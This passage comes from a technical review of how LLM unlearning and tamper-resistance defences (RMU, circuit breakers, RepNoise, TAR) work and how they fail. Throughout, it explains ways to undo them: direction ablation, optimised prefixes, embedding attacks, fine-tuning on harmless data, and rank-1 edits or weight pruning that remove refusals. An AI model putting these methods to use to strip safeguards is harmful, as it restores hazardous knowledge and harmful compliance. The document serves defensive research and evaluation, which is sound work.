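A deeper change does not necessarily erase facts from the model. When Guo and colleagues retrained an RMU model on one group of facts, they recovered 98% of the lost accuracy on a separate group. If the model had stored those facts only in neurons in three layers, and RMU had overwritten those neurons, retraining on unrelated facts could not have brought the lost facts back. The overwritten outputs probably helped the model retrieve facts stored mostly elsewhere, and a little training repairs the retrieval. Xiao and colleagues recovered only 62% with a similar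 test, so the size of any permanent loss remains uncertain.

### Why the length of the vector matters

RMU grew out of an earlier method, CUT, which pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that CUT worked because it made the activations longer. The direction did not matter, since a random vector of the same length did just as well.

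In one experiment, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target vector with a direction associated with true statements. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still lost the hazardous knowledge, and their scores rose on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. So a developer can use almost any direction to make a model forget, but the choice may affect what else the model does.

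Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic study of activation length in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They kept the target length at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. In the early layers, the activations on hazardous text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 because each layer adds to the residual stream, and training barely changed them.

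The worked example accounts for this pattern. Keep the signal at length 10 and vary the length of the added vector:

| Length of added vector | Signal left after rescaling | Cosine between stream and $u$ | Forget loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 84% | 0.54 | 30% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.98 | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.995 | 99% |

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding a vector shorter than the signal hardly weakens the signal and removes less than a third of the loss. Removing the rest requires cancelling the signal, which training failed to do in the later layers. If RMU worked mainly by destroying stored facts, there would be no obvious reason for it to fail where the activations grow larger than the target.

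When Dang and colleagues increased $c$ at layer 7, the cosine between the activations and $u$ moved towards 1, as in the table. WMDP accuracy fell further, but MMLU accuracy also fell significantly. Their remedy for the later layers, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple, usually five, of the original activation's length (the middle row of the table). It made unlearning effective at most layers. At layer 7, it lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for their own run of ordinary RMU. MMLU accuracy fell to 55.0% with Adaptive RMU and 56.8% with ordinary RMU.

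Their theory of the gibberish starts from the assumption that, on hazardous text, the stream at the chosen layer is

$$h = c\,u + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the question was. To a first approximation, the logits follow a normal distribution whose average depends on $c\,u$ and not on the prompt. As a check, they gave the original and defended models 3,260 WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity, let each model write 30 tokens per question, and recorded the highest logit at every step. In the defended model these values were lower and more tightly bunched, as one would expect if every question looked much alike to the later layers.

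The assumption is good enough to explain why the output fails, but it can't be quite right about $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were only random noise, ablating $u$ would leave only noise, and the model would still be guessing. Instead, after the ablation, it got more than half the biology questions right, so this small error term must contain most of what the model needs to answer them.

Dang and colleagues added a fixed amount of noise to the residual stream at layer 7 and measured how much the next layer's output changed. In the defended model, it changed very little. This fits the earlier findings but doesn't necessarily show robustness, because the defended model's residual stream vector is already very long, and adding a short noise vector barely changes its direction.

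It also helps explain an early result in RMU's favour. Li and colleagues ran a standard automated search for prompts that make a model comply against Yi-34B. The original model complied in under 50 steps, while the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Such a search is guided by the gradient, which measures how the output would change if each token of the prompt changed. Dang and colleagues point out that when the stream stays close to $c\,u$ whatever the tokens are, the gradient is almost zero and can't guide the search. They count this as a strength of RMU, and it does protect against that kind of search. But a search that fails for this reason provides no evidence that the knowledge is missing, and a different optimised prefix later brought an RMU model to nearly 55% on the biology questions.

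### What sets off the disturbance

The disturbance depends on neurons the model already had, so whatever activates those neurons also triggers the disturbance. They seem to respond more to vocabulary than to danger. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and compares it to a step function. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the model distorts its activations there and at every later token.

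According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single token from the forget set can make an RMU model misbehave on a harmless query, even if the token is there by accident. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training, and proposes adding random noise during training to make the model less sensitive to such tokens.

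RMU can lower a model's accuracy in virology without lowering it in chemistry, but it can't separate the dangerous parts of virology from the rest. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary exam questions, from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance. Accuracy fell from 65% to 45% in computer security, but only by about five points in college biology and one in college computer science. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the forget set, and accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%.

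*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes RMU's damage to harmless knowledge to its uniform disturbance. Hazardous and harmless knowledge share many internal features, and RMU adds the same vector regardless of which ones are active. The paper proposes a disturbance that depends on the features instead. The damage also helps in judging what the model still knows. A model that had forgotten only the hazardous facts would still pass an introductory virology exam, while one whose activations fill with noise at the word "virus" would fail it whether or not it had forgotten anything.

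### Turning activations away from their old direction

Three months after Li's group published RMU, some of the same researchers extended the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful behaviour in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce a harmful answer. Their main method, representation rerouting, has no fixed target. Its loss on harmful text is

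$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h_0 \rVert}\right),$$

the cosine between the new activation $h$ and the original activation $h_0$ for the same text, with negative values counted as zero. The loss vanishes once the two are at right angles, and it doesn't matter which of the many directions at right angles the new activation takes. A retain loss like RMU's keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

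In principle, the rerouting loss targets the old signal more directly than RMU's loss does. In the example, the original activation is $(10, 0)$, and the loss reaches zero only if nothing remains along the first axis. But training can remove most of the loss the way RMU does, by adding a large vector. Adding one of length 100 along the second axis lowers the cosine from 1 to about 0.1 and leaves the 10 in place. Zou and colleagues report that activations on harmful text often become much longer after this training, although the loss doesn't depend on their length. This is consistent with rerouting working partly by adding something much larger than the old signal, but it doesn't prove it.

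The timing is also similar. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, with the loss at layers 10 and 20. When they gave the trained model the start of a harmful answer to continue, its activations at layer 10 differed from the original model's while it was still reading those opening words. Its activations at layer 5 were unchanged.

Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but it failed to converge in their setting. Their target was a unit vector, which may have been too short for those layers, as in the later layers that Dang's group studied. Another variant, which drew a fresh random vector at every step, worked when all the entries were positive and failed when they were centred on zero. This may be because vectors with random positive entries all lie within about 30 degrees of the direction in which every entry is equal, so even fresh draws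 pull the activations the same way, whereas vectors centred on zero average out to zero. If so, "random" is a slightly misleading name for RMU's target, since any two vectors drawn the way RMU draws them are only about 41 degrees apart. The defence needs a consistent direction to push towards, and that consistency also lets a single ablation undo much of it.

Rerouting gives each activation its own direction to avoid, so it needn't add the same vector everywhere, and removing one direction might restore less. Zou and colleagues found the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts inside a model and steered the activations along it. The ordinary Llama-3 model then complied with 91.2% of harmful requests, and the rerouted one with 8.7%. But they took that direction from within each model, whereas the Zephyr researchers took theirs from the difference between the original model and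 the defended one. The result therefore shows that rerouting withstands steering aimed at refusal, but not whether the defence has a removable direction of its own.

Other evidence also suggests that the harmful behaviour remains accessible. Zou and colleagues optimised the vectors that represent a prompt inside the model, which is more powerful than choosing words, and got 9.6% compliance from the rerouted Llama-3 model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) adjusted that test and raised its success rate by more than 80%. Both tests used the same weights. Changing only the input was enough to get around the circuit breaker, so the model still contained whatever it needed to give a harmful answer.

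### Do other unlearning methods have a removable direction?

RMU's loss specifies the direction in which training shifts the model's activations. Most other unlearning methods train only on the model's outputs, making the right answer less likely or another answer more likely, so there is no obvious reason why they should shift activations along a single direction.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found that it largely does, at least on a small scale. They translated TOFU, the benchmark about 200 fictitious authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught its facts to two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Then they removed what the models had learned about two of the authors. Their main method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, in this case "I don't know" to the correct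 answer. They also tried gradient ascent and NPO, but not RMU. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On this measure, unlearning in English lowered the English-trained Qwen model's score from 93 to about 3.

These methods changed activations mainly in the later layers, where the model turns an answer into words. Activations in the early and middle layers stayed close to what they had been before unlearning. RMU, by contrast, disturbs the residual stream before most of the network has processed it. These methods seem to let the model do most of its computation and interfere near the end, which is closer to the toy model whose last layer turned "Paris" into "Rome".

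To find a direction, Xiang and colleagues took the model as it was before unlearning and made it unlearn a different group of authors. They averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer, using only English questions, and subtracted that average from the activations of the model they wanted to test. Although they computed the average without using the facts they hoped to recover, subtracting it restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also worked to some extent on questions in the other four languages. Random vectors of the same strength produced much smaller gains.

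This design is cleaner than the RMU ablation in one respect, because the direction came from unlearning other people's biographies rather than from prompts in the same domains as the test. The direction must therefore represent something general about how these methods suppress answers. With DPO, it may be a tendency to say "I don't know", which would be the same for every author. Gradient ascent and NPO use no such phrase, but they gave the same pattern.

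The recovery figures are best read as upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention and the number of layers it covered using the same questions they scored. They did this to measure the worst case. Each forget set had only about 40 questions. The models had learned the facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are easier to remove than those learned in a model's original training. If they are right, less should be recoverable here than after unlearning older knowledge, which makes a recovery of 50% to 90% more striking. But removing knowledge of two authors is a much smaller task than removing knowledge of virology, and a method that suppresses 40 answers with a single shift may need a more complicated change to suppress thousands.

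## What do RepNoise and TAR change that earlier unlearning did not?

After unlearning with earlier methods such as RMU, a modest intervention can largely restore the lost capabilities. RepNoise and TAR were designed to prevent this. RepNoise disrupts the model's representations of harmful text at every layer instead of one, while TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. Both make a model harder to retrain, at least under some conditions. There is much less evidence that either removes more information than RMU does, and some of the developers' own experiments suggest that neither does.

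### RepNoise's three-part loss

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that already refuses harmful requests. They suspected that ordinary safety training only routes around harmful capabilities, which would explain why fine-tuning restores them so easily. Their training data pairs each harmful question with two answers, one harmful and one safe. The loss is

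$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first term is the model's ordinary prediction error on the safe answers, so reducing it preserves harmless behaviour. The last term is the same error on the harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training increases it. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random noise. It compares a batch of activations $a$ with a batch of random vectors $n$, using a similarity $k$ that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

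$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(n,n')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,n)}.$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs. If the activations have the same distribution as the noise, all three averages are equal and the term is zero.

Both terms for harmful text apply at every layer, to the vector that each MLP block adds to the residual stream. RMU instead acts on the residual stream after a single layer. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$, the program applies the model's output layer to the MLP vectors, much as the logit lens does, and raises the prediction error at each layer. Neither term applies to the question's tokens, because the model has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

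To test RepNoise, the researchers fine-tuned the original and defended models on harmful answers in six ways, varying the amount of data and the size of the updates. A separate classifier then scored the models' answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original model started at 0.05 and ended between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model never exceeded 0.13. The RepNoise model's MMLU score fell by only a point, and it learned harmless new tasks as well as the original did. RepNoise training used the same examples as the attack, but the results were similar when each used a different half of the data.

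Both terms for harmful text were necessary. Without the noise term, the model still resisted the weakest attack (0.08) but not the strongest (0.71). When the term that raises the error on harmful answers was removed instead, the model scored 0.77 even after the weakest attack, worse than with no defence.

### The information argument

The case for adding noise treats the network as a chain in which the input $X$ determines the activations $Z$, and the activations determine the output $Y$. Each step can lose information about the input but can't create any, so

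$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

If the activations on harmful text were pure noise, $I(X;Z)$ would be zero and the output couldn't depend on the text. This first step is sound. To extend the argument to fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues adapt a formula for the probability that training moves a model from one set of weights to another. They conclude that the starting weights least likely to become harmful are those that minimise $I(X;Z)$.

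The three-weight network from earlier is a counterexample. With the lookup blocked ($g = 0$), its activations are zero for every question, so $I(X;Z) = 0$, the lowest possible value. Yet training on the WHO fact also brings back the Pac-Man fact, because the weights still hold it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states this objection in its title.

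The derivation also has a problem with a sign. One factor in the formula is

$$e^{-(L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}})},$$

where $L_{\text{start}}$ and $L_{\text{end}}$ are the errors on harmful text before and after the attack. With $L_{\text{end}} = 1$, raising $L_{\text{start}}$ from 2 to 5 multiplies this factor by $e^3$, or about 20. According to the formula, then, a higher starting error makes the harmful weights easier to reach, but the proof counts it as making them harder to reach. The researchers also drop a term that they acknowledge might play a major role. The argument is best read as the motivation for the method, and the case for RepNoise rests on its experiments.

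### How deep does the change go?

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's success to its depth, meaning that it removes information about harmful text across all the layers. They compare it with adversarial loss, a shallower defence that raises the error on harmful answers without adding noise.

The RepNoise paper first measured how far each layer's weights were from those of an original model that had already been successfully attacked. With the adversarial loss defence, the largest distances were in the last layers, while with RepNoise they were spread fairly evenly across layers. These distances don't measure how much either defence changed the original model, because the attack had changed the reference model's weights too. If the attack moved a layer's weights by 3 units and the defence didn't change that layer, the distance would still be 3. The contrast between the two defences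 is still informative because both were compared with the same attacked model.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain what these distances mean, so they ran a more direct test. They repeated the defence with some layers frozen, so training could not change them, and then attacked the resulting model.

| Layers frozen during the defence | Weakest attack | More data | Larger updates |
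|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The defence fails completely if it can't change layers 0 to 10. The weakest attack then corrupts the model more easily than it would with no defence. Freezing layers 20 to 31 has little effect, so the defence depends on changing the early layers, though there is no sign that it has to change all of them. Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern for RMU, which worked at layers 3 to 10 but failed at later layers.

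In the table, freezing the last layer alone raised the score to 0.67 in the attack with more data, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. This difference is most likely due to chance. Repeating the full defence with two other random seeds gave scores of 0.75 and 0.77 after the strongest attack, instead of 0.11. The results for layers 10 to 20 could also be partly luck. Those for layers 0 to 10 are more convincing because, with those layers frozen, the defence failed against all three attacks.

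Next, the researchers applied the output layer to the activations at each layer and recorded the probability of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Adversarial loss made the harmful texts less likely mainly near the last layer, while RepNoise did so fairly uniformly at all layers. But RepNoise's training directly lowers almost exactly these probabilities at each layer, so the result confirms that the training met its objective on this measure. It is only weak evidence that the information is gone, because a layer can carry information in a form that the output layer doesn't use.

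They also plotted the last layer's activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the RepNoise model, the points for harmful texts were much closer together than in the other models, and the researchers saw no structure among them. But moving points closer together doesn't by itself remove information. If every distance shrinks to a tenth, a linear probe can separate the points as well as before by using weights ten times as large. The plot also leaves out thousands of other directions, and even in the two it shows, the harmful texts remained separate from the harmless ones.

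### A probe that reads harmfulness

The most direct evidence for removal comes from linear probes. Rosati and colleagues ran 15,000 question-answer pairs, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations at each layer. They trained probes on 80% of the pairs to tell harmful from harmless, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Accuracy was significantly lower for a RepNoise model than for the original model or the one trained with adversarial loss. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on harmful data did not raise it.

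This probe measures whether a model can recognise harm, not whether it knows how to cause it. A model also needs this recognition to refuse harmful requests, so there is little reason for a good defence to remove it. Even in the undefended model, the probe's accuracy doesn't track harmful behaviour, since harmful fine-tuning made that model far more harmful without raising the probe's accuracy.

A second problem is that the probed model was an earlier version of the defence, with $\beta$ set to 4 instead of the 0.001 used in the main experiments. When the test was repeated with the main setting, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than on the original model, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.065$). Yet the main setting defended much better, scoring 0.12 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.65 for $\beta = 4$ (lower is better).

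| Setting | Drop in probe accuracy | Harmfulness after strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 4$ | clear | 0.65 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.3 points, not significant | 0.12 |

If RepNoise were resistant because it removes this information, the ranking should be reversed. The only two settings with both measurements contradict the proposed explanation, although two are too few to establish a trend.

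It is unclear which term in the loss lowered the probe's accuracy. The researchers suggest it was the term that raises the error on harmful answers, since the equation attaches $\beta$ to that term. But the algorithm and the tuning appendix in the same paper attach $\beta$ to the noise term.

### What the resistance depends on

As a control, Rosati and colleagues ran the six attacks on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing beforehand. Its harmfulness scores after the attacks were between 0.46 and 0.86. They dismissed it as a poor control because the network was only imitating the harmful text it had trained on. But this means that the harmfulness score is a weak measure of what a model knows, and that a lack of information doesn't make a network hard to train. If RepNoise had only removed information, the defended model should have learned to produce harmful text at least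 as readily as the random network did. Its scores stayed below 0.14, so something in its weights must have hindered the training.

The researchers also defended several Qwen models and found that very low harmfulness scores often came from models that began writing nonsense during the attack. Llama-2-13B, however, could still refuse fluently after an attack.

The resistance also depends on the model having already learned to refuse harmful requests. RepNoise lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B without safety training from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning then raised it to as much as 0.73. Removing harmful information should work about equally well whether or not a model has learned to refuse, so this result makes more sense if RepNoise mainly protects existing refusals.

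RepNoise failed when the attacker's questions came from a different collection. The defended model still scored 0.14 or less when attacked with five categories of harm, such as crime and violence, that had been left out of the defence. An attack with 100 questions from the original collection gave a score of 0.06, but 100 questions from a different collection raised it to 0.74, though many of them covered similar subjects. If RepNoise had removed what the model knew about crime, the source of the questions shouldn't have mattered. The defence seems to depend on the kind of text it was trained on. Adding other examples from the new collection to the defence's training data brought the score down to 0.01.

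Stronger training on the original collection also defeated RepNoise, with a score of 0.74. In the probability test, the resulting model looked much like an undefended model after an attack.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues also begin by pushing activations towards noise, but they don't rely on it for resistance. Their first stage, random mapping, gives each token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector $r_t$. On hazardous text, training minimises

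$$1 - \left|\frac{h_t \cdot r_t}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert r_t\rVert}\right|$$

at every layer, where $h_t$ is the residual stream at that token, while an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set protects other abilities. The loss is zero when the stream lies along $r_t$ in either direction. The stream would then identify the current token and carry almost nothing from the rest of the sentence. RMU pushes all hazardous tokens towards one vector, so a single ablation can undo much of its effect. Random mapping uses a different vector for each token, so that shortcut should work less well.

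The second stage consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program takes the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text, as an attacker would. At several points along the way, it measures how well the attack is going on other hazardous text and calculates which changes to the weights would make it go worse. The outer loop applies those changes to the weights as they were before the attack, together with changes that protect performance on the retain set. The program then discards the attacked copy and starts again, 750 times in all. In symbols, it minimises

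$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\overline{\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \delta)} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights before the attack, $\delta$ is the change the attack makes to them, and the bar is an average over attacks.

The calculation treats $\delta$ as fixed, although it depends on $\theta$. Suppose an attack on a single weight ends at 1 whether the weight starts at 4 or at 6. No choice of starting point could then weaken the attack, but under this approximation the end point would still appear to move with the starting point. The method can only work if the end point does depend on the starting point. That is more plausible after 64 steps than after training long enough to converge, which is one reason to expect the protection to weaken under longer attacks.

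Much depends on the outer loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. An obvious choice is to make the attacked model's prediction error as large as possible. When the researchers tried this, the error shot up in the first steps of the attack and then quickly came down again. They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

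$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, entropy is highest, at $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, when every token has the same probability. The defence therefore trains the model so that its predictions on hazardous text are close to uniform after someone fine-tunes it on such text. In the simulated attacks, this objective eventually kept the attacker's error high at every step.

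### What happens inside a TAR model under attack

RepNoise has been analyzed layer by layer, but no study has done the same for TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report weight distances, freezing tests or activation measurements across layers.

Apart from later work with probes and prompts, most of the evidence concerns how the model behaves during fine-tuning. In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues track the prediction error on hazardous text through an attack of 1,000 steps, far longer than the attacks simulated in training. For about the first 200 steps, entropy stayed close to its maximum, and the error never fell below 7. At an error of 7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-7}$, or about 1 in 1,100. In a model treated with LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, the error took fewer than 20 steps to drop into the range where hazardous knowledge returns.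 Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps made TAR's protection last longer.

They also tested each stage separately on Llama 3 8B, averaging WMDP biology accuracy over 26 attacks. The original model scored 70.5%.

| Defence | Before attacks | After attacks | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Random mapping alone | 27.3% | 61.6% | 79% |
| Simulated attacks alone | 47.3% | 35.5% | none (accuracy fell) |
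| TAR (both stages) | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

Random mapping hides the knowledge about as well as RMU does and is almost as easy to reverse. The resistance comes from the simulated attacks. A model trained only against those attacks still answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, so it plainly retained much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning it on data that included hazardous biology then lowered its score by almost 12 points, although such training would ordinarily preserve or improve a model's knowledge of biology. This suggests that training against simulated attacks works more by making the model break when someone trains it on hazardous text than by removing knowledge.

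Tamirisa and colleagues report another sign of this among the limitations of their work. When a TAR model's hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, its general knowledge was low too, whereas other defended models usually kept their general abilities. The damage seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the biology-defended model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But the researchers warn that ordinary users who let hazardous text into their training data may end up with a poor model.

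TAR lowers general ability even before anyone attacks the model. On the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% after TAR, but only to 65.8% after RMU. When the simulated attacks had a quarter of the weight in the loss, accuracy fell only to 62.5%, but accuracy on hazardous biology after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded on the version trained for that purpose, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model and 74.5% on a RepNoise model. Hossain and colleagues reimplemented the refusal version of TAR and found only a modest reduction in harmfulness under the original paper's attacks. They point out that another widely available version of TAR simulates just one training step instead of 64, so results reported for "TAR" may concern quite different defences.

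### Did the protection last?

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the released RepNoise and TAR models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, keeping close to the original experiments. For RepNoise, they first changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. The original result fell within the range of outcomes from five runs with different orders, but at the two larger update sizes, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The defence failed consistently when they used a standard training program in place of the researchers' own.

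TAR showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published attacks five times each, and at least one run of every attack raised WMDP biology accuracy from about 25% to more than 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, because of a software fault, their tests had used only data orders that had occurred during the defence's own training. In a corrected test with five new orders, the protection held for 500 steps and then became unpredictable. They first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but their revised paper claims hundreds.

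Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. In these attacks, the gradients that guide training were extremely large in the first few steps, and the model's error jumped. They suspect the resulting updates were large enough to wreck the model. When they changed the fine-tuning to avoid this early instability, the jump largely disappeared and the hazardous knowledge returned every time.

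An example with a single weight $w$ shows how steepness can block training without removing anything. Suppose the attacker wants to reach $w = 0$ and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, where a larger $k$ makes the error steeper. With step size $\eta$, each training step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta k$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the distance to the target shrinks by 10% per step. If a defence raises $k$ to 30, the multiplier becomes $-2$, so each step overshoots the target and doubles the distance. But the target hasn't moved, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the distance would shrink by 30% per step, faster than before the defence. A model with billions of weights is far more complicated, but the example shows why an attack that fails by overshooting is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

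If TAR does create such instability, it isn't clear how the weights produce it. One possibility is a large change in the singular values of the weight matrices, which determine how strongly each layer amplifies its input. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found no significant change of this kind in existing defences. Under one of the paper's more effective attacks, a RepNoise model passed 60% accuracy after about 26 training steps, only slightly later than an RMU model, which took about 23. TAR models took about 70 steps on average, with wide variation between runs.

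The evidence against removal is stronger when the attacker's data contains none of the supposedly removed material. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless question-answer pairs, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. Those pairs can't have taught it a wide range of harmful answers, so whatever it needed to produce them must have survived the defence. In the original paper, Rosati and colleagues found a smaller effect after training on a large set of ordinary instructions. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the undefended model rose from 1.02 to 1.68 and the RepNoise model from 1.16 to 2.13.

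Qi and colleagues trained a TAR-defended model only on biology text from the defence's own retain set, and most of its WMDP accuracy returned. They describe this text as unrelated to the hazardous material, which is a little too strong. It consists of biology texts that a language model had classified as not about cell biology, and some of these could still bear on WMDP questions. But the model had already trained on the same collection during the defence and still scored near chance, so it more likely regained access to knowledge it had never lost than relearned it from that text.

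## How do the weight changes compare with those of ordinary safety training?

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training are meant to change a model more deeply than ordinary safety training, which researchers have come to regard as shallow. But in one study that applied RMU, an unlearning method, and refusal training to the same model and examined its internals, RMU was easier to reverse. A defence can look shallow on one measure but not on another, because "shallow" can refer to how few weights a behaviour depends on, how few directions a weight change has, which layers it affects, or how soon its effect fades as the model writes an answer.

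### How few weights does refusal need?

In early 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), asked how little of a chat model they could remove and still destroy its refusals. They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's prediction error $L$ on a collection of refusals:

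$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|.$$

The score multiplies the slope of the error by the distance from $w$ to zero, so a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01. The researchers scored every weight again on ordinary helpful answers, then chose the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Without the second scoring, removing the top-scoring weights cut the 7B model's average accuracy on six general tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model has to interpret a request before it can refuse it, so many weights are used for both refusals and ordinary answers.

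With the second step, zeroing less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests, while its general accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing directions instead of single weights had a similar effect and required removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5%.

These figures measure the share of weights that refusal depends on, which can be much smaller than the share that safety training changed. Training could have changed every weight in the model slightly and still left refusal dependent on 3% of them.

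Fine-tuning can undo refusals without overwriting the weights that matter most for refusal. Wei and colleagues froze those weights and then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. With 50 examples, the model complied with 91% of harmful requests when nothing was frozen and 85% when about two thirds of the weights were frozen. Freezing made a large difference only with ten examples, where it reduced compliance from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights, a hypothesis they take from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of how preference training reduces toxic language.

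### One direction, or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied activations instead. They subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones to get a direction. Ablating this direction in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters stopped them from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses might be dangerous.

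Ablating a direction $\hat{r}$ from everything a matrix $W$ writes to the residual stream has the same effect as changing the matrix itself by

$$\Delta W = -\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top W).$$

This change is a column multiplied by a row, so its rank is 1. A rank-1 change to each such matrix is enough to switch refusal off.

Safety training could still have made a change of rank higher than 1. For example, training could change the first matrix of an MLP block so that 200 neurons each detect a different kind of harmful request, and change the second matrix so that all 200 write along $\hat{r}$. The change to the first matrix can then have a rank of 200, while the change to the second has a rank of 1. Ablating $\hat{r}$ removes what the 200 neurons write along it but leaves the neurons themselves in place.

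Later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. In one, researchers found families of directions that could each control refusal. In the other, researchers separated the direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing, and found that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusing tasks the model can't do. But steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

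Arditi and colleagues' own results also varied with the developer's default instructions. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without those instructions and 22.6% with them, so it could still refuse by some means other than the removed direction.

### The first few words of an answer

"Shallow" got its best-known meaning from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. (Qi also led the later tests of RepNoise and TAR.) Here depth refers to the position in the answer, not to the layer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to 96.1% of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see where the chat model differed from the version without safety training, they gave both the same harmful answers and compared the models' predictions at each token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

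$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

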